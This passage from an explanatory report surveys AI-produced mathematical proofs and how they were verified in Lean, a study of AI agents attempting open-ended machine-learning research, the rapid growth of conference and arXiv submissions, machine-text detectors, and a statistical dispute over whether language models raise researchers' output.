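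In December, an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem, also with a counterexample. The problem concerns linear operators, rules that move every point of a space while keeping straight lines straight and the origin fixed. Rotating a globe, for example, leaves the axis in place and turns the plane of the equator onto itself, so the axis and the plane are "invariant subspaces". Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator with limited stretching on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the natural extension of ordinary geometry, has a closed invariant subspace (one that includes its own limit points) other than the origin alone and the whole space. The model built an operator that has none.

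Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the outside group Go Check Yourself reports that it rebuilt the computer version of the proof and ran it through three independent checking programs. The group also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, which mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces.

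### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these results is about prime numbers. There are 25 primes below 100, and they become rarer among larger numbers. A standard formula estimates how many lie below any given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that this error grows hardly faster than the square root of the number. Bernhard Riemann stated it as the claim that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line.

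In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved. That was a fair reading of the August result, but on 20 November Alpöge released a full proof of the hypothesis, made with Claude.

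People contributed more here than in the unit distance case. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one where two approaches looked likely to combine, while Claude supplied a key idea near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) adds that the work took months of repeated exchanges. Alpöge is the main source for this account, so outsiders cannot easily judge how far Claude would have got with a less expert partner.

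Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and not as a written paper. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. In a Lean proof, every definition and step is written as code, and a program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

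Volunteers checked the code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four tests. First, the formal statement has to express the Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already examined it. Second, the code has to compile without errors, which dozens of people confirmed on their own machines. Third, two tools compared the theorem the code proves with Mathlib's version, in case an altered definition had made the statement trivially true. Fourth, Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the whole proof. Two of these checkers come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

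Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) points out that Claude wrote one of those two checkers. This would be worrying if the proof depended on that checker alone, but the official kernel and programs by unrelated developers gave the same result.

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford published a 940-page draft proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil's post was headed "Hurried Announcement" and came a year earlier than planned. Torres recounts that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months, which is the older way of checking a proof. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

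Lean checks only the code, so a successful check does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved another famous problem by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations. Separately, Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the accompanying Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

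### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 preprints on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. If AI produces papers in bulk with little in them, this release should show it. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that most results came from a single prompt.

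*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 63 per cent of the 372 problems in the release have full solutions and another 27 per cent have solutions to special cases. This means the model fully solved about 230 problems, or roughly 6 per cent of those it attempted. Ninety of the 372 appear on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, although AI models did the ranking. Leech and colleagues put at least three at the level of work that wins a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

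OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is very few, but a day is little time to read that many papers. In November, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, from the number theorist Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project, reported that about 45 per cent came with computer-checkable proof code, and human readers have to find any mistakes in the rest.

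The many failed attempts matter less than unpublished versions do on Chatbot Arena, because a proof is correct regardless of how many other problems the model failed to solve. The failures do matter for judging how reliable the model is. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, complains that OpenAI did not disclose the procedure or the model's design or training. Marcus also lists the failure rate as unknown, though OpenAI's figure of 4,000 gives a rough idea of it. The complaint about method is well founded, since only ten of the results came with the prompts that produced them.

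Mathematicians who know the problems mostly think highly of the results. The probability theorist Olle Häggström spent years on several of the problems in the 1990s and early 2000s without success. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, Häggström (2026) calls the release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. One result is a method for computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in slightly fewer than n log n steps. The saving is so small that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, does not expect anyone to use the method soon. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the other results, but expects practical value to come later if mathematicians absorb the new ideas and apply them elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians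 who advised OpenAI took a similar view and called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson points out that nobody asked Srinivasa Ramanujan for his identities either. The statement is also partly mistaken, because mathematicians had posed many of these problems and tried to solve them. Unlike the search-engine papers described earlier, the release can't be compared against a weak baseline, because an open problem in mathematics is one that nobody has solved.

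### Physics and AI research

The best evidence in theoretical physics comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations with definite answers. A typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Physicists had already chosen the questions and worked out answers, so the model corrected some results but did not make discoveries as models have in mathematics. Still, physicists will probably attempt more of these calculations if they can get a day's work done for $3.

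Much research has no definite answer to check results against. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on this kind of work. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was how to describe and control the personas a language model adopts. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was built for.

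The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as they would conference submissions. The paper on personas scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired computing environments that kept crashing. Most of the colleagues Kirgis's team polled beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The original authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

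The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures, beginning with poor judgement about what a good paper requires. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap".

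The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. AI reviewers rejected draft after draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. They did not start over when an approach failed. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and the one working on personas settled on a method after five hours despite having planned 42 hours of exploration. They managed their resources badly, finishing with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Over the six days they drifted from their instructions, and both final papers broke the conference's page limit.

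Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which may have affected how they designed the test and interpreted the results. The test also had no human comparison, so although the original researchers spent months on their papers, nobody knows how a skilled outsider would have done in six days.

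As a check, the researchers gave the second question to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software. It failed in most of the same ways, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show what current agents can do. The pattern of failure is more informative, because the agents in the original runs had plenty of money and time left and did not use them to try something new.

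### Why do checkable problems fall first?

Mathematics suits language models partly because a program can grade a proof, which makes proofs good material for reinforcement learning. Checking helps just as much once the model is in use, because a model that usually fails can still be very productive if its errors are caught. If a model attempts 4,000 problems and gets 400 right, a checker that never accepts a false proof lets us discard the 3,600 failures automatically and keep the 400 sound results. If the model instead wrote 4,000 papers, 400 of them good, and a reviewer accepted all the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones, we would also keep 360 bad papers. Nearly half of what we kept would be wrong, which could make the model close to useless.

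Kirgis and colleagues considered whether AI reviewers could provide the missing check on open-ended research. The reviewers consistently rejected the bad papers, which is encouraging. But no agent wrote a good paper, so the study could not show whether the reviewers can distinguish good papers from bad ones or reject almost everything.

It also helps if someone has stated the problem precisely. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that AI's greatest mathematical successes have been answers to Erdős's questions, and describes the unit distance problem as simple to explain and deep. Erdős had already found a question worth asking. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment were also given a question, but they had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer it.

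Only 78 of the 372 results in the October release are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs. This suggests that models can succeed even where they can't simply search for an odd object and test it, as with the Jacobian map. Marcus raises a broader doubt, that the system may depend so heavily on Lean and artificial training data that its ability does not carry over to anything else. The poor papers on AI research are consistent with this, but different and weaker models wrote them. A better test would be to give the model behind the October results an open-ended question, but OpenAI has not released that model.

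### Does a proof nobody has read add to understanding?

Lean had checked important proofs before 2026. Huxiu mentions a 2021 proof that Peter Scholze devised and Lean then confirmed. Lean has also confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians still have to work out why that proof succeeds. One person reading 20 pages a day would need about 34 years to read the written version.

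The proof is clearly progress on Bird's account. Mathematicians had long believed the Riemann hypothesis, and now they have conclusive grounds for it, even if those grounds are the results of several checking programs. The proof is also immediately useful within mathematics, because many theorems had been proved on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, and they now hold without that assumption.

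The proof counts for much less on Dellsén's account, at least for now. Mathematicians already used the hypothesis to predict how primes behave, so confirming it adds little to what they can predict. Explaining why primes behave this way would greatly increase understanding, but the explanation has to come from the argument itself. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas from the code.

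Machine proofs differ a good deal in how well people understand them. Tao arranged three results that appeared on 20 November by how far people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. The unit distance proof came with a companion paper explaining it, and Sawin soon improved the result. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had worked through it by 19 October. One of them called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

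There is some reason for optimism about the longer proof too. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so specialists should recognise many of the parts. Models may also help to shorten and explain it. Aaronson raises the more worrying possibility that people could leave AI models to understand and apply the ideas as well. New theorems might then keep appearing rapidly while mathematicians understood a shrinking share of them.

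## How fast is the literature growing, and how much of it do language models write?

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in one day was exceptional, but the ordinary literature is growing quickly too. NeurIPS received 42 per cent more papers in 2026 than in 2025, and arXiv's monthly total roughly doubled in two years. Language models help write many of these papers, but nobody knows exactly how many, and researchers dispute how much of the growth the models have caused.

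### The counts

NeurIPS has the longest record. The table's figures up to 2024 come from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics. The 2025 count comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and the 2026 count comes from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026).

| Year | NeurIPS submissions | Change from previous year |
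|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,240 | +34% |
| 2018 | 4,856 | +50% |
| 2019 | 6,743 | +39% |
| 2020 | 9,467 | +40% |
| 2021 | 9,122 | −4% |
| 2022 | 10,411 | +14% |
| 2023 | 12,345 | +19% |
| 2024 | 15,671 | +27% |
| 2025 | 21,575 | +38% |
| 2026 | 30,709 | +42% |

Submissions grew by an average of 18 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025, dipping in 2021 and then growing faster each year for four years. Growth was faster still in 2026, at a rate that would double submissions about every two years. Submissions had already grown by 43 per cent a year from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a conference can grow this quickly without help from language models.

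The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another of the field's main conferences, has grown faster still. According to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), submissions rose from roughly 490 in 2017 to 19,525 in 2026, or about 51 per cent a year. They grew by 60 and 68 per cent in the last two years. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a report that the 2027 conference will probably receive more than 60,000, three times as many as in 2026. ICML had 26,600 valid submissions in 2026. *Rejoinder* (2026), a statistical paper on peer review, called it the largest machine learning conference in history, but NeurIPS overtook it within months.

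arXiv covers physics, mathematics and several other fields as well as AI. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first increase works out at about 10 per cent a year and the second at 40 per cent. If the earlier trend had continued, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, so the real figure was 63 per cent above the trend. In October the total reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

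AI papers account for a disproportionate share of the increase. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions to arXiv's "cs.AI" category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the other categories roughly doubled. Part of the difference may be relabelling, because authors choose the category when they submit, and work on language models can fit under AI, machine learning or language processing.

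### What ICLR's acceptance rate measures

ICLR accepted 5,355 papers for 2026 and reports an acceptance rate of 27.4 per cent, which is a share of all 19,525 valid submissions. These include 5,042 withdrawn papers and 779 that the organisers rejected for breaking rules. The wording in ICLR's retrospective suggests that the rate covers only the 13,763 papers on which the conference reached a decision, but the acceptance rate for those papers was 38.9 per cent.

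Counting the withdrawn papers is reasonable if their authors gave up after seeing poor reviews, and the number of reviews suggests that most did. ICLR collected 76,139 reviews, which is about four per paper if the withdrawn papers were also reviewed. If only the papers that reached a decision were reviewed, it is 5.5 per paper, a lot for a conference short of reviewers. The 27.4 per cent rate is therefore more relevant to an author deciding whether to submit. An author who has seen the reviews and stayed in has better odds. A conference could appear to become more or less selective just by changing which of the two rates it publishes.

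Submission counts also overstate the number of different papers, because authors often send a rejected paper to another conference. Suppose each conference accepts a quarter of what it receives and authors keep resubmitting until they succeed. Each paper is then submitted four times on average, so 10,000 new papers a year produce 40,000 submissions. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulated a research community over ten years and found that resubmission alone raised annual submissions from 193 to 489. Adding 10 per cent of the original number of researchers each year raised submissions only to 364.

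The simulation shows that resubmission can greatly increase the number of submissions, but not how much it does so at real conferences. Resubmission also raises the number of submissions more than their growth rate. Once most authors are resubmitting, it stops pushing the total up unless they become more persistent or conferences reject a larger share. NeurIPS's rejection rate has been steady, with about a quarter of submissions accepted every year since 2021. A preprint normally goes to arXiv only once, so arXiv's doubling is better evidence that people are writing more papers.

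### More people or more papers each?

The number of papers equals the number of authors times the average number of papers each one appears on, divided by the average number of authors per paper. Modest growth in the first two factors can therefore produce much larger growth in the literature. If both grow by 30 per cent and teams stay the same size, the number of papers grows by 69 per cent.

The number of researchers in the field has grown. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process* describes people from backgrounds as different as statistical physics and psychology joining the NeurIPS community. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2025 the number of reviewers grew by half at NeurIPS and doubled at ICLR, faster than submissions at either conference. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that the number of reviewers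 at ICLR then rose by only 18 per cent for 2026, to 21,674, while submissions rose by 68 per cent. Reviewer numbers are a rough guide to the size of the field, however, since organisers can recruit more widely when they are short of reviewers.

The movement of researchers into AI can explain why AI grows faster than other subjects, but not why the other arXiv categories also doubled. A physicist who switches to machine learning posts more papers in one category and fewer in another. For the whole server to double in two years, either many new authors must have joined or existing authors must have posted more. Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author across open repositories, and says that AI tools contribute to it by making parts of research faster and easier.

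Machine-assisted writing is hard to separate from the other causes of growth because it contributes to them. It lets established researchers finish more papers, and it may let people who would otherwise not have tried write a first AI paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* points out that researchers cannot tell from conference counts whether automation caused the growth. To find out, they need to know which papers a language model helped to write.

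### How detectors recognise machine-written text

Some detectors are trained models that classify passages of text. The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view and need not report experiments, used a commercial one called Pangram. The track allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains machine-written text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. NeurIPS (2026) reports that 273 of 969 submissions (28.2 per cent) scored 100 per cent.

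Some of those papers may be only partly machine-written, because a window counts in full even if a machine wrote only part of it. When the organisers repeated the test with windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring 100 per cent fell to 2.2 per cent. But the smaller windows also missed machine-written text. All ten papers that the organisers had generated entirely with ChatGPT scored 100 per cent with the larger windows, and none did with the smaller ones. The true number of papers written wholly by machine could be well below 273 or well above the roughly 21 that the smaller windows picked out.

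False alarms on human writing seem to be a minor problem here. The organisers tested 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT, and none scored even 50 per cent. Even if Pangram wrongly gave 2 per cent of human papers a perfect score, that would account for only about 19 of the 273 papers, and an error rate that high would have only a 4 per cent chance of producing no mistakes in this control. The organisers also gave ten human-written passages to a language model with different instructions. Pangram flagged none of the passages that had received only permitted editing, and none in which the model had written 20 per cent or less. The organisers then rejected 178 submissions and, for another 123, asked the authors to prove that they had done the substantive writing themselves.

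The position-paper track is not typical of the literature, because an argument without experiments is probably the easiest kind of paper to hand over to a chatbot. Pangram classed only 1 per cent of the accepted papers at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. The share of papers counted as AI-generated also depends on the threshold. In a sample of 2026 papers from the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, 2.1 per cent scored 100 per cent, but 43.7 per cent scored at least 50 per cent, up from 5.6 per cent a year earlier. The same detector measured both years, so this increase is strong evidence that machine-written passages have become much more common.

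No detector of this kind can show who did the research. Authors may have run careful experiments and let a model draft the text, or written a paper themselves about experiments that a model invented. ICLR looked for references to nonexistent documents, a more direct sign of carelessness. Its program checked every submission's references against bibliographic databases and web search results. Because the program raised many false alarms, at least three people examined a flagged paper before the conference rejected it.

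The other common method compares word frequencies. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before 2023, then measured word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They used these frequencies to calculate how much more probable the words of any new sentence were in machine text than in human text. Their estimate of α, the share of machine-written sentences in an abstract, is the value that makes the whole abstract most probable.

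For example, suppose an abstract has three sentences. The first is ten times as probable under the machine frequencies as under the human ones, and the other two are ten times as probable under the human frequencies. The probability of the abstract is then proportional to (1 + 9α)(1 − 0.9α)², which is highest when α is about 0.3, close to the one sentence in three that looks machine-written. The detector flags an abstract when the estimated α exceeds a threshold, usually 0.1.

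At that threshold it flagged 14.7 per cent of papers, and at a stricter threshold of 0.5 it flagged 5.4 per cent. We cannot read these figures as the share of papers written with language models, because that share depends on the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector flags 15 per cent of abstracts and catches 80 per cent of the machine-assisted ones. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, about 13 per cent of abstracts are machine-assisted, but if it wrongly flags 10 per cent, only about 7 per cent are. Kusumegi and colleagues add that their method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit what a model wrote. It also examines only abstracts. Their data end in June 2024, so we can infer little from them about how researchers write now.

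### Do researchers who use language models publish more?

Kusumegi and colleagues collected about 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (for social science and law), leaving out the core AI subjects so that the boom in AI research would not distort the result. They treated the month when their detector first flagged an author's abstract as the month that author adopted language models. Then they compared the author's output before and after that month with the output of similar authors whose work the detector never flagged.

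In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, researchers who adopted language models went on to submit 36.2 per cent more papers on arXiv, 52.9 per cent more on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent more on SSRN. The increases were largest, up to 89 per cent, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and smallest for those in English-speaking countries with names the study classed as Caucasian. This is what we would expect if the models mainly make it easier to write in a second language. The study states that it does not establish cause and effect.

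Five months later, *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) argued that the method used to date adoption can produce such a rise by itself.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, each submits either two papers or none every month, with equal probability, for an average of one. A useless detector flags one paper in five at random. In January, 500 researchers submit nothing, so they cannot be flagged. The other 500 submit two papers each, and the chance that neither is flagged is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so 320 of these researchers also go unflagged. The 820 unflagged researchers submit 640 papers in total, an average of 0.78 each.

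Researchers who receive their first flag in February were not flagged in January, so they averaged 0.78 papers that month. In February they submitted two papers each, because only researchers who submit something can be flagged. From March onwards it no longer matters whether the detector flags them, so their average returns to one. A study that compares March with January will find a rise of 28 per cent, even though nobody has changed their habits and the flags are meaningless.

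A control group of researchers who are never flagged does not solve the problem. They must avoid a flag every month to stay in the group, so they average 0.78 papers throughout. Their output looks steady, which makes the other group's rise look real.

Renault and colleagues derive a general formula for the false rise in output when papers arrive at random around a constant average. If the detector flags a share p of papers, the month before the first flag has only 1 − p times the normal output, so later months appear higher by a factor of 1/(1 − p). With p at 14.7 per cent, the false rise is 17 per cent. A perfect detector would not remove it, because it comes from choosing the first flag as the starting date.

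They confirmed this in a simulation of 100,000 authors whose average output never changed. When they dated adoption by the first flag, they found a statistically significant rise in output 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent when the dates were random. They then rebuilt the arXiv part of the study, replacing the detector with flags that carry no information about language models. The table shows their average results converted to percentages.

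| What triggers a flag | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| The language-model detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract (average of three tests) | 45% |
| Chance, for 10, 20 or 30 per cent of papers (average of three tests) | 35% |
| The detector, applied to papers from before ChatGPT | 12% |

An abstract containing the word "data" thus predicted a rise in output about as well as one that seemed machine-written. The last row also shows that the detector produces false positives, since it identified "adopters" before ChatGPT was released.

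### What survives the criticism

The original team replied that summer in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the false rise exists but argue that the placebo tests exaggerated it, because its size depends on how many papers are flagged and some placebos flagged far more than the detector did. When they randomly flagged papers at the detector's rate of 14.7 per cent, the detector still showed a rise about 13 per cent larger than the random flag's (interval 7 to 18 per cent). At the stricter threshold, the difference was 20 per cent.

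When the critics flagged a tenth of papers at random, they found an apparent rise of 17 per cent, and when they flagged a fifth, the rise was 36 per cent. With 14.7 per cent of papers flagged, we would therefore expect a rise of roughly 26 per cent, which again leaves part of the 43 per cent unexplained.

The reply also argues that even a matched random flag is too strict a comparison. If language models raise output, their users submit more papers and so receive more random flags, which means the placebo estimate includes some of the real effect. To avoid this problem, the team tried four designs in which the low month before the first flag could not bias the result. In one, they identified adopters from their 2023 papers and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17 per cent, or 25 per cent with the stricter threshold. The same comparison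 on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. This design has no control group, so the increase may also reflect other things that changed between 2022 and 2024.

Another design compared newly flagged authors with authors who had submitted the same number of papers that month but had not yet been flagged. Some of this control group were flagged later, so it contained the same kind of distortion as the treated group. The rise was 7 per cent (interval from 5 to 9 per cent). Kusumegi and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because future adopters in the control group raise its average. In the remaining two designs, authors who used more AI in one quarter submitted more papers in the next, and flagging the most machine-like abstracts gave a larger rise than flagging the least machine-like ones.

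The association remains after correction, but it is smaller than the paper first reported. The reply calls the false rise small relative to the measured association, but in its own figures for the lower threshold, the random flag accounts for more than half of the rise on arXiv. A range of about 7 to 25 per cent is a fairer summary of the corrected estimates than the original 36 per cent. Neither the comment nor the reply gives corrected figures for bioRxiv and SSRN. The original study dated adoption the same way there, so its estimates of 53 and 60 per cent are probably too high as well.

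Even the corrected association may not be caused by the models. Someone who is finishing a doctorate, or has just joined a large laboratory, might both start using a language model and submit more papers for that reason. Kusumegi and colleagues say that none of their new designs addresses this problem. An experiment that gave only some researchers access to a model could, but it would now be hard to find researchers willing to go without.

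The criticism does not affect the study's findings about writing style. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers without signs of machine assistance, but a lower chance for machine-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal, which is a useful check because many of the preprints had had little time to reach a journal. Reviewers can no longer rely on polished, complicated writing as a sign of careful work.

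In September 2026, arXiv submissions were 63 per cent above the earlier trend. Even if the disputed 36 per cent gain in output were correct and every author had started using language models after 2024, it would fall well short of explaining that increase, and some authors had already adopted them by then. Either the newer models raise output by much more than those of 2023 did, or much of the increase has other causes. Newer models can run experiments and draft whole papers, so a larger effect is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it with a method that avoids the first-flag problem.

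## Does a larger literature bring more scientific progress?

The number of papers has grown far faster than any available measure of scientific progress. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "production-progress paradox" and fear that AI will make it worse. There is reasonable evidence that science now advances less per paper and per researcher than it once did. It is much less clear that science as a whole has slowed, or that language models have affected its pace.

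### The production-progress paradox

The number of papers scientists publish doubles about every 12 years, and the seven countries that spend most on research quadrupled their spending between 2000 and 2021. Yet according to Narayanan and Kapoor, scientific progress has stayed constant or slowed. If so, a tool that makes papers quicker to produce may add little to progress. They compare speeding up paper production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

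The conclusion that AI will do harm also depends on the claim that the flood of papers is itself slowing science. This claim rests on two arguments. The first is that scientists can read only a limited number of papers, so an unfamiliar idea is more likely to go unnoticed when more papers are published. The second is that universities count papers when they hire and promote, so a long, risky project is bad for a scientist's career.

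The main rival explanation is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because new tools and fields keep giving scientists fresh problems to work on, though they accept that it may partly explain slowdowns within a field. The difference matters for AI because, if problems are simply getting harder, faster tools should help even if each paper contributes less than before.

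Mathematics has since provided a partial counterexample. Each solution that OpenAI's model found to an open problem in October 2026 is progress in itself rather than a proxy for it, even if mathematicians still have to understand the proofs.

### Are ideas becoming more expensive?

Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing the growth that research produces by the number of researchers. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so by this measure research productivity fell by a factor of about 18. Narayanan and Kapoor report that research productivity has also fallen for crop yields and life expectancy.

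The result depends on measuring growth in percentages. Doubling the transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in the early 1970s and means adding billions today. If we counted the transistors added instead, today's researchers would look far more productive than their predecessors. Still, Bloom's figures show that steady exponential growth requires ever more people, similar to the diminishing returns in the Chinchilla formula.

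Nobel prizes are another measure of progress. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and found that the later ones seemed about as important as the earlier ones. This suggests that extra money and people did not produce greater breakthroughs. Matt Clancy found that 90 per cent of the discoveries honoured in 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with 50 per cent in 2015. Either important discoveries have become rarer or the committees take longer to recognise them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that all these measures have flaws, and that the trend in total progress is less certain than the trend in progress relative to money and people.

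### Why might large fields stop promoting new ideas?

A researcher who reads 200 papers a year can cover 20 per cent of a field that publishes 1,000 a year, but only 1 per cent of a field that publishes 20,000. Researchers in the larger field depend more on famous papers, which they cite to show where their own work belongs.

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans (2021) looked for this effect in citation data covering 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They measured how unequally citations were distributed using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper receives the same number and close to 1 when a few papers receive nearly all of them. They also checked how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed over time. They concluded that a deluge of papers leads to "ossification of canon". In the largest fields, new papers rarely joined the most-cited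 group, and those that did had not gained attention gradually.

Chu and Evans acknowledge that the passage of time could also explain the pattern. A young field may try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because it works. In that case, a stable set of famous papers would be the cause of the field's size rather than its result.

AI does not fit the theory well. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) calls the theory very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily test, such as deep learning. The Transformer fits this exception, since it displaced the LSTM even though the field was already large and growing fast.

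### Is science becoming less disruptive?

Much of the debate concerns the CD index, also called the disruption index, which scores a paper by how later papers cite it:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. Researchers usually count citations for five years. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 12, the score is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2. The score is 1 if later researchers cite the paper and no longer cite its references, and −1 if they always cite it together with its references.

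In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average score had fallen for decades in every major field. Critics replied that changes in citation habits and record-keeping could lower the score even if science had not changed.

Reference lists, for example, have become longer. If two of the six researchers who cited only the paper in the example also cited one of its sources, F would fall to 4, B would rise to 4, and the score would drop from 0.2 to zero. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) raises this problem.

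Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found another. If a database is missing a paper's references, B and R are both zero, so the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. If 95 of 100 papers have an average score of 0.02 and the other five score 1 because their references are missing, the overall average is 0.069. If better record-keeping later reduces the five to one, the average falls to 0.030, although the papers are no less original. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 did have them. When they removed every paper and patent with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

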